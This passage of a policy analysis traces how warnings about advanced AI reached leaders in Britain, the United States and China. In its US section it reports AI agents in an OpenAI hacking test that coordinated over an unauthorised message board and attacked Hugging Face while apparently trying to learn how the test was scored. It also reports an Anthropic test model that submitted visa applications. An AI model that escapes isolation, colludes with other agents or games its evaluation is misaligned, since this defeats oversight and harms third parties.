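A parliament could write the second and third into law fairly easily, because an official can check whether a company reported an incident or let an inspector in. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first, as AISI's directors had just told Burnham. The fourth is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, since their developers cannot choose who downloads them. None of the four requires a company to stop if it can't meet the others. On this point, Burnham's position was still far from that of the 70 MPs and peers who had asked him in September to back a ban on superintelligence.

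He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before Britain takes over the G20 presidency at a meeting in Miami.

Burnham's ministers have since kept to the order he set. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that they would seek an international agreement before introducing any dedicated AI law at home. The same day, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). On 4 December the King launched a set of principles developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the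 principles leave humans responsible for the most consequential decisions, and that the drafters did not intend them as a system of regulation.

### What changed Burnham's position?

In his own explanation to the MPs, Burnham said that while preparing for the G20 he had begun to hear comments "from various quarters" that pointed to a change of approach. He named AISI, the companies and other leaders. People in the AI industry had told him that intervention was needed, and he said "even they" were becoming worried.

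If he is right, the decision to act on AI came before many of the briefings. He committed to a G20 agreement in September, needed something to propose, and consulted people who told him the problem was worse than he had thought. The briefings would then explain why his language became much stronger between September and November, but not why he took up the subject.

Burnham's G20 plan predated both the letter from AISI's directors and the attack on the pensions ministry by two months, so neither can have caused it. The letter is also unlikely to have produced the four principles. It reached Burnham on a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon he had the principles, a new cabinet committee and a press release. De Zoete and his co-director were probably writing down for publication advice that AISI had already given in conversation. Burnham's office mentions such conversations "over recent days". Some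 of the money also came earlier, since the Budget had already set aside another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services.

The cyberattack could have affected the timing and the tone, and some of the measures fit it. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, and promised an amendment under which the government would review whether its own services should come under the new cyber security rules. A government would do these things after an attack on a ministry even if nobody had mentioned recursive self-improvement. The principles on control and verification fit the advice from AISI and the companies much better than they fit the attack. Burnham might have announced them anyway, to a less attentive audience.

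Parliament's influence is harder to judge. The letter from the 70 MPs and peers came about a week before the G20 plan, and the government rejected its main request. In mid-November Liam Byrne's committee published a report on AI safety, and Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed it. Officials may well have borrowed from the report, but transparency and independent checks are standard proposals in this field, and they could have found them elsewhere. Backbench pressure may have mattered more by making it politically harder for Burnham to say nothing.

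Public concern was certainly growing. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July, though ControlAI's poll cannot show a rise because it is a single reading. But concern is hard to separate from the other explanations. Coxon's post came from a former company employee, so the public was partly responding to the same insiders whom ministers were hearing in private.

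Washington may also have influenced what Burnham said publicly. He told the committee that he was calling for guardrails "to use President Trump's phrase", which suggests that he was choosing words the White House could accept. He may have held this view for some time before he thought it useful to say so.

Burnham's own account deserves some caution, because any politician would rather credit scientists than admit to following the news. Government records could partly settle what influenced him. If officials had drafted the four principles before the attack on the pensions ministry, the attack can have affected only how he presented them. If AISI had been giving the same warning since the spring and he responded only in November, something other than the advice must have changed.

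### Is the government overreacting?

Some critics think fear has led ministers to focus on the wrong problem. Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction will miss real dangers, such as economic and social upheaval. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that has already happened. She cites damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting.

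Burnham's evidence for a rising danger was also weaker than it sounded. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and reports may have risen partly because victims have learned to look for AI. His office was more careful than he was about the attack on the pensions ministry. It said that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI tools and that investigations were continuing.

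His defenders can reply that he has not done anything very drastic. The principles do not require any company to slow down, and incident reports and outside inspection would be useful against fraud and cyberattacks even if no AI system ever escaped control. He also told the committee that he did not want to spread alarm. Any overreaction so far is mostly in the language. A ban would be much harder to defend on evidence that AISI itself calls highly uncertain.

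### Does it depend too much on the companies?

Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Britain's record makes this somewhat plausible. Hassabis and Amodei spoke to Sunak just before he announced his summit and to Burnham just before he announced his principles. Companies helped write the King's principles. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests.

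Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey he cites of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good reply to the claim that the fear is a marketing trick, though sincere people can still favour remedies that suit their firms.

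Britain's difficulty would remain even if every executive were honest. AISI can test a model for hacking skills on its own computers. Outsiders have a much harder time measuring how far a company's AI is speeding up that company's research, because the evidence is mostly internal records and unreleased systems. So the government probably has the least ability to check what it is told about recursive self-improvement, the most alarming subject in the directors' letter.

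Byrne also said at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would follow Burnham's principles. Burnham's office says he has asked them to be transparent. Starmer's promised law could have required this of companies that wanted to do business in Britain. Ministers now want to wait for an international agreement, which would need the United States and China, as Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI*. Until then, AISI will see what the companies agree to show it.

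## Case history: the United States, from Biden to Trump

Any agreement of the kind Burnham wants would need the United States, where some officials heard warnings about advanced AI before ChatGPT existed.

### Gladstone AI and the State Department

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who ran an AI start-up, became worried in 2020, when they concluded from OpenAI's GPT-3 that making models bigger would keep making them more capable. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that they left their company and spent a year doing research and briefing senior defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. By late 2021 they were running courses for American officials on weaponised AI and loss of control. He says in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that their audience ranged from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff.

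In autumn 2022 the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, to assess the risks of advanced AI. The firm interviewed more than 200 people, including company executives, worried researchers and sceptics, and had government weapons experts challenge its draft recommendations. Its action plan, published in March 2024, recommended that the government impose interim safeguards on developers and set up an "AI observatory" to watch for threats. A regulator and rules on legal liability would come later.

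Washington created no such regulator. Harris says that before ChatGPT, almost any policymaker took the warnings seriously but didn't know what to do about them. Afterwards, he says, the debate polarised, with big technology companies lobbying for light rules and others demanding a complete stop, which he thought unrealistic. This is one briefer's memory, and officials may have been polite to him. But it fits the experiments in Brazil and Denmark, where politicians seemed to learn more easily about questions that were not yet politicised.

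### Biden's order and the Senate's closed forums

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft met Vice-President Kamala Harris at the White House. President Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". In June he met researchers and critics of the industry in San Francisco. Seven companies made voluntary promises about safety in July, and on 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests.

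Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI, which gave him more to worry about. Some of the scientists who briefed Biden talked mainly about AI's benefits. His council of science advisers, whose members included the mathematician Terence Tao, met him that September to discuss how AI could help research, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*.

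The Senate held nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised them with another Democrat and two Republicans. More than 60 senators attended the first, as did Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Schumer asked his guests whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, stayed away, complaining that Schumer had invited monopolists to advise Congress on how to make them richer. One of the last forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part.

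Access was therefore excellent, but it led to little legislation. The show of hands had been easy to win because nobody had to say what the rules should be. In May 2024 the four organisers published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the regulation to Senate committees. Congress passed no general law on AI safety.

Because Biden had acted by executive order, Trump could undo his policy without Congress. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, and the government lost its power to make companies report to its AI testers. The AI Safety Institute, which employed the testers, survived, but in June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

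### Vance reads a scenario

In May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues about the arrival of superhuman AI. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Vance had understood the problem well. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, American officials keep going for much the same reason, and the AI systems eventually take over. But understanding the scenario did not make him favour a pause. A reader who already sees China as the main danger can finish *AI 2027* more determined to win the race.

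Congress was also hearing from outside groups such as ControlAI, though on a small scale. On 18 September 2025 about 80 people attended a forum in the Capitol that the Federation of American Scientists organised with the Future of Life Institute, which funded it. Participants included two House Democrats, Ted Lieu and the physicist Bill Foster, and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

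The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records that participants disagreed about when AGI might arrive and even about whether the term was useful. They agreed more readily on "no-regrets" actions, preparations that would be worthwhile however fast AI progressed. These included government planning for emergencies, better coordination between agencies and efforts to learn more about the technology.

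The organisers then drew up a more specific list of options, which no participant had to endorse:

- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, such as automate research
- government capacity to test models independently
- war games and contingency plans, including for loss of control
- a secure way for companies to report incidents without fear of punishment
- a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
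- closer work with allies, especially those that supply AI hardware

Nothing on this list requires a company to slow down, which helps explain why people with different forecasts could accept the general approach. The two named legislators belonged to the minority party, and Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk years earlier, so the forum had little chance to persuade anyone with power. Some of the list resembled what the Trump administration set up a year later, but by then officials had much more immediate reasons to want it.

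### Mythos, Fable and the Treasury secretary

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected banks and other institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skills had alarmed AISI. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, called in the heads of the largest banks to warn them about it. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve then went at least three months without access to the model, so it could not test what it had warned the banks about.

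Senior officials went through days of round-the-clock alarm, according to unnamed insiders in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money, and that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems helped draw the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, into AI policy. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, obtained an internal Treasury report that described AI as a "significant risk" to the whole economic system, according to Raw Story's *Leaked report shows Trump admin knows of threat* (2026).

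Policy followed within weeks. On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testers examine new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order asking all developers for early access. He had postponed an earlier version, and the final one cut the time for voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's "latest victory".

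A week later the administration went beyond voluntary measures. Anthropic had publicly released a model called Fable on Tuesday 9 June, with assurances that it was safe. On Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards. By Friday morning Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross were discussing what to do. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. When that failed, they imposed export controls that forced the company to pull it, according to the Politico article *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026).

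Few warnings about AI have led to government action so quickly. Jassy was answering a request for feedback, so officials already wanted his view. He described a specific flaw that engineers could check, the government had a legal power it could use immediately, and the remedy affected one product from one company. A scientist warning of loss of control has none of these advantages. The evidence is indirect, no official has an obvious power to use, and any serious remedy would affect the whole industry.

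### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest evidence about loss of control came a month later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it believed were isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent evaluation group, published these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

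If incidents persuade leaders where arguments fail, the break-in should have done so. But Trump had asked for voluntary reviews of models in June, before it happened, so it cannot have been the original reason for them. At a meeting on 4 August, the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed a voluntary framework for these reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covered the meeting in the same newsletter as OpenAI's account of how the agents had coordinated. The break-in may have made the companies readier to cooperate, but outsiders can't easily tell, because officials kept many details of the new process confidential, as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported.

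California reacted more directly. In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### "Hoax"

By September Trump's aides openly disagreed about regulating AI. Wiles and Bessent were open to some regulation, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the federal government to stay out of the way, according to reporting by The Atlantic summarised in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut ties with Anthropic because it would not drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, feared that regulation would slow development and reduce competition.

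Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. On 14 September the president appeared to dismiss the effort. He wrote on his social network that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also mocked Dario Amodei, who had called for the industry to slow down, as a "perfect little angel".

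Trump's posts were a poor guide to what his government was doing. His officials had already warned the banks, arranged early access to new models and forced one off the market. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that they were privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. On 15 September, both Republicans and Democrats pressed Bessent about AI at a House hearing that was supposed to be about finance (Williams, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*, 2026).

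Trump did not change his position at first. In late September, he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", around the time he told the UN that he would resist attempts to restrain it. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that even Xi Jinping sounded more cautious than Trump.

Then, on 29 September, he signed an accord with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised to "self-police" through internal and external reviews of their technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

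On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

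Over those two months Trump went from denying the danger to admitting some of it. His opposition to binding rules did not change.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and its task force deals with systems that already exist. An official who hears a scientist warn about superintelligence may therefore think the scientist means the next generation of chatbots.

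Clayton chairs the force. His vice-chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer who has chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the government's personnel office. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the force also commissioned a study of risk in three areas:

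1. cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
2. biosecurity, and technology with both civilian and military uses
3. "model control and accountability"

The third area of study could include loss of control, although the president had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax a month earlier.

The force did not discuss any new laws, but it warned companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to take responsibility for them (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). This system resembles the reporting channel on the Federation of American Scientists' list. The hub on the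 same list is modelled on the counterterrorism centre, which is part of Clayton's office. Either idea could have come from the forum, but both are obvious responses to a summer in which companies had many incidents to report.

The choice of Trump's council of science and technology advisers to write the risk study is more questionable. When the White House announced the council's first members in March 2026, they included Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, and Sacks was one of the two chairs (Deseret News (2026)). Executives know a great deal about the technology, but Meta and Nvidia both signed the September accord, and a finding that voluntary promises are too weak would cost them money.

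Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The idea is a natural one for a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. American stockbrokers already police one another through such a body, but they also answer to a regulator with legal powers. Kupor argues that outside audits and reports to company boards can rival government oversight because they bring serious consequences under securities law. He may be right about harms that would cost shareholders money, but securities law protects investors and is less useful when the damage falls on everyone else.

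On 3 December the six companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

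The government's AI testing centre, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. By November, however, its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Their findings may now reach decision-makers faster, but testers who answer to a president's staff may hesitate to report something the president has called a hoax.

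### What moved the president?

Trump's advisers are the most likely explanation for his change of tone. By mid-September several of the most senior wanted some oversight, and the measures he accepted were ones they had been preparing. Briefings seem to have influenced the advisers first. Bessent, the best-documented case, heard about a threat to payment systems, which he was responsible for protecting. Gold and Talcott (2026) reported on 22 September, in *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’*, that he was under consideration as the president's "AI czar". Similarly, the legislators Zelizer studied picked up information from briefed officemates almost as well as from a briefing.

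A president whose views depend on a few aides may lose those views when the aides leave. Wiles directed AI policy for eight months and is no longer chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that the staff changes created.

Incidents had a less visible effect. Trump wrote his "hoax" posts two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in alone had not changed his mind. The task force's demand for prompt reports suggests that the summer's incidents did influence his officials.

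Public opinion probably mattered too. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and the midterm elections were on 3 November. A voluntary accord and a task force with a memorable name were quick ways for Trump to show voters that he was acting. Kupor told Curi that the government had to show it took people's anxieties seriously, which suggests that officials were paying attention to these concerns. But the election was probably not Trump's only motive, since his officials extracted deadlines from the companies a month after it.

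Rivalry with China limits how far the administration will go in restricting AI. Trump attached it as a condition to his remark about guardrails, Vance raised it when asked about a pause, and Kupor said everyone in the administration agreed "we need to win". Even so, Trump doesn't always choose the toughest policy towards China. In mid-November, after the White House had ordered a crackdown on Chinese firms' remote use of American AI chips, he said he understood both sides and worried about "a blow-up with China" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026), in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). He seems to use the rivalry more consistently to argue against domestic rules than to guide trade policy.

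Who delivers the warning also matters. Burnham telephoned Amodei for advice, whereas Trump made fun of him. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and one of its models had just been forced off the market, so a president inclined to doubt its warnings had plenty of excuses to do so. Clayton can say many of the same things without giving the president those excuses.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

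Vance has suggested that AI companies have a hidden motive for asking the government to regulate them. Sacks was more specific in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. On this view, Anthropic wants strict rules because they would hurt its smaller rivals.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. The first point is stronger because a company trying to crush small competitors would be unlikely to back a law that exempts them. But it doesn't rule out Anthropic gaining an advantage over rivals of similar size.

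The administration's record also fits badly with the charge. If the industry had been frightening officials to get strict regulation, it should have welcomed the 90-day review. But Politico described the cut to 30 days as a victory for the industry, and Jeremie Harris complained in 2024 that large technology companies were spending heavily to keep rules light. The warning that led to Fable's withdrawal came from Amazon, which did not obviously benefit from giving it. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the withdrawal, though it also sells its own AI models.

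A subtler version of the suspicion is more plausible. Large companies may sincerely fear the technology and still prefer to write the rules themselves. The August framework was confidential, and smaller developers, who knew less about its contents, were unhappy about it. If Clayton allows a self-regulatory body, the six signatories will be well placed to run it, and they would gain from that whether or not the danger was real.

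The sceptics have interests too. Sacks and Kupor both come from venture capital, where rules that burden start-ups are bad for business, and Lutnick's department exists to promote American trade. Officials cannot tell from anyone's interests whether a warning is true. Engineers were able to find out whether Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, whatever Amazon hoped to gain by saying they could. The auditors due by 31 December could provide some independent evidence on the larger claims about loss of control, but the companies will choose and pay them.

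## Case history: China, where scientists lecture the Politburo

American officials often cite China as their reason for not slowing down. China's leaders have also heard warnings about AI, but outsiders know much less about those warnings. Burnham published AISI's letter the day after he received it, while the Chinese leadership publishes Xi Jinping's views on AI but almost never what an adviser told him.

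### How a study session works

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, regularly meets for study sessions. Hu Jintao introduced the current format after becoming general secretary in 2002. A session lasts about two hours, and an expert's lecture usually takes up most of it. The general secretary, now Xi, then speaks. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary of Xi's remarks, but the party does not release the lecture or slides.

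ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, describes how these lectures are prepared. Xi sets the priorities, then party staff choose a lecturer and work with them until the text fits those priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 spent more than three months preparing, and a lecturer may go through three dress rehearsals. Xi is therefore unlikely to hear anything that surprises him. If experts change any minds, they probably do so during drafting, when party staff ask questions and decide what to keep.

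Scientists give fewer Politburo lectures than one might expect. The party's own list, *二十届中央政治局集体学习* on People's Daily Online, covers 24 sessions between October 2022 and April 2026 and names a lecturer for 20 of them. Eight of the lecturers came from universities. The others worked for the party, the army, ministries or state research institutes, and their subjects included religion, employment and the history of China's frontiers.

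Some sessions have preceded action. Xi held one on military governance in July 2023, and nine generals lost their posts that December. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted Xi's remarks from a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain. Officials evidently treat the published summary as an instruction. But according to ChinaTalk, the sessions mostly spread a view the leader already holds. That makes them almost the opposite of Burnham's phone call to Amodei, because Xi uses the expert to tell his officials what to think.

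### The AI sessions of 2018 and 2025

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the first lecture on AI in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the second on 25 April 2025. Each lecture came about two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough, the first after the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and the second after ChatGPT's release. The second also followed the worldwide success that winter of new models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If party staff began three months of preparation in January 2025, they would have finished in April, and a Chinese success rather than a scare would have prompted the session.

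In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic question, technology, lever and resource (Zhang, Sun and Gong, *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理*, Xinhua, 2026). He also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". In 2025 he repeated that phrase, but added that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and challenges, and asked for technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, write in *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, DigiChina's Stanford-hosted specialist forum, that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". The summary had a whole paragraph on safety, where similar documents have a sentence or two. Wagner and Zhou add that Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 and an emergency plan revised in February 2025 already provided for similar systems.

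Xi did not say which risks he meant. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that the summary did not mention language models, agents or AGI. She thought the choice of Zheng, whose field was not the one then booming, confirmed that the Politburo had no special interest in them. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and warned that technology has caused disasters before. He has also listed giving machines self-awareness among the field's great challenges, a goal that fits poorly with a strong concern about losing control of them.

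A third lecturer, Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), may have touched on the subject when speaking to the Politburo in January 2026. The published topic was developing future industries, but CAICT is a state institute that tests AI models, so Yu could have described real test results.

### Advisers who warn about AI

In China, academics have more say in AI policy than their American counterparts and company executives have less, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024). Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when drafting policy. Several of the most prominent academics have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe.

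In 2021, Gao Wen co-wrote a paper about an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. He and his co-authors wrote that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The paper is weak evidence that the Politburo has heard this argument, because it came three years after his lecture, and in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that people were creating a species far more powerful than themselves, and "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi had recently sent him a public letter praising his scientific work, but the letter does not show that Xi shares his fears.

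Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, had the most visible influence on official texts. He chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which wrote in 2021 that AI must always be under human control. Xi used nearly the same words two years later. Xue has also lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019, on emergency management.

Xi's remarks in 2025 resembled the thinking of Yao and Xue, and ChinaTalk concludes from this that their ideas found "resonance" at the top of the party. But the party had asked for monitoring and early warnings against biological hazards in 2024, and its drafters may have reused that wording for AI. Even so, officials who apply it to AI presumably think AI could cause an emergency.

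Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee on AI governance and runs a safety institute in Beijing. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, but nobody has published what he tells Chinese officials.

### A safety institute and its foreign contacts

Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to AISI. It debuted during the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews.

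The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents China abroad and advises the government. In June 2025 its website was only in English, and it did not test models itself, though its members did. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 people.

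At its launch, the association proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Singer and colleagues believe its founders are sincerely worried, but suspect the government backed it mainly to secure a place in international discussions. The association's name fits that suspicion, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Both can be true, and even a body created for foreign audiences may give its members more influence at home.

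Much of the momentum came from unofficial diplomacy, meaning talks between scientists or former officials who report back to governments. Yao helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines for developers, and the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese company, also signed. That June, eight months before the association appeared, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a national safety institute when Max Tegmark raised it.

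Companies' safety promises spread in a similar way. Zhipu was the only Chinese firm to sign an international set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version. Singer and colleagues argue that foreign ideas can take hold in China without a treaty if Chinese insiders adapt them to Chinese aims.

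Scott Singer argued in the DigiChina forum that the scientists' ideas had reached Xi. He said that Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from statements such as the one the scientists' dialogue issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk disagrees, and its argument is stronger. Xi's Chinese word meant "international", which Xinhua mistranslated as "global". More importantly, the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, in a passage about helping poorer countries to use it, so he may have picked up the phrase without the scientists' idea.

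### Foreign visitors

Foreigners have also tried to warn Chinese leaders directly. Elon Musk visited Beijing in the spring of 2023. In an online discussion with two members of Congress that July, he said he had warned senior officials on the trip that a superintelligence built in China could end up ruling the country instead of the Communist Party. He thought the point had resonated.

Musk chose his argument well, since it appeals to the party's interest in keeping power and doesn't require much concern for humanity. But he is the only witness who has described the conversation. China issued rules on generative AI that July, but it had published a draft in April, before his visit. The final version was less restrictive than the draft, which suggests he hadn't frightened anybody. The party's love of control also doesn't necessarily make it afraid of AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute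 argued in the DigiChina forum that Beijing was more likely to promote such a system and look for ways to govern it.

Henry Kissinger, then 100, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. In October he and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in the journal Foreign Affairs that America and China should negotiate limits on AI. The article is good evidence of what Kissinger believed that year, but not of what he told Xi about AI or what Xi thought of it. Also in October, Xi launched his Global AI Governance Initiative, which included the principle of human control. Xue's committee had written down that principle two years before Kissinger's visit.

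Business leaders still have access. On 13 October 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang discussed the development and governance of AI with foreign members of a Tsinghua advisory board chaired by Tim Cook of Apple. Ding welcomed their support for the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has set up in Shanghai. The visitors praised China's achievements in AI and said they were committed to its market, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Xinhua reported no warnings from them, and people who depend on Chinese customers and factories have a reason not to give any.

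### Reading the official language

Since so little else is public, analysts study small changes of wording.

| Date | Speaker or body | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi, at the Politburo session | AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee | AI "always under human control" |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI "always remains under human control" |
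| July 2024 | Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| April 2025 | Xi, at the Politburo session | "unprecedented" risks; monitoring, warnings and emergency response |
| July 2026 | Xi, speaking in Shanghai | AI "always under human control"; timely measures against loss of control |

Translation makes these phrases harder to compare. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and can refer to a system that doesn't behave dangerously, to public order or to national defence. Early Chinese AI rules required *anquan* evaluations of algorithms, mainly to keep politically sensitive material off the internet. An English reader who sees this translated as "safety evaluation" may imagine something like AISI's work.

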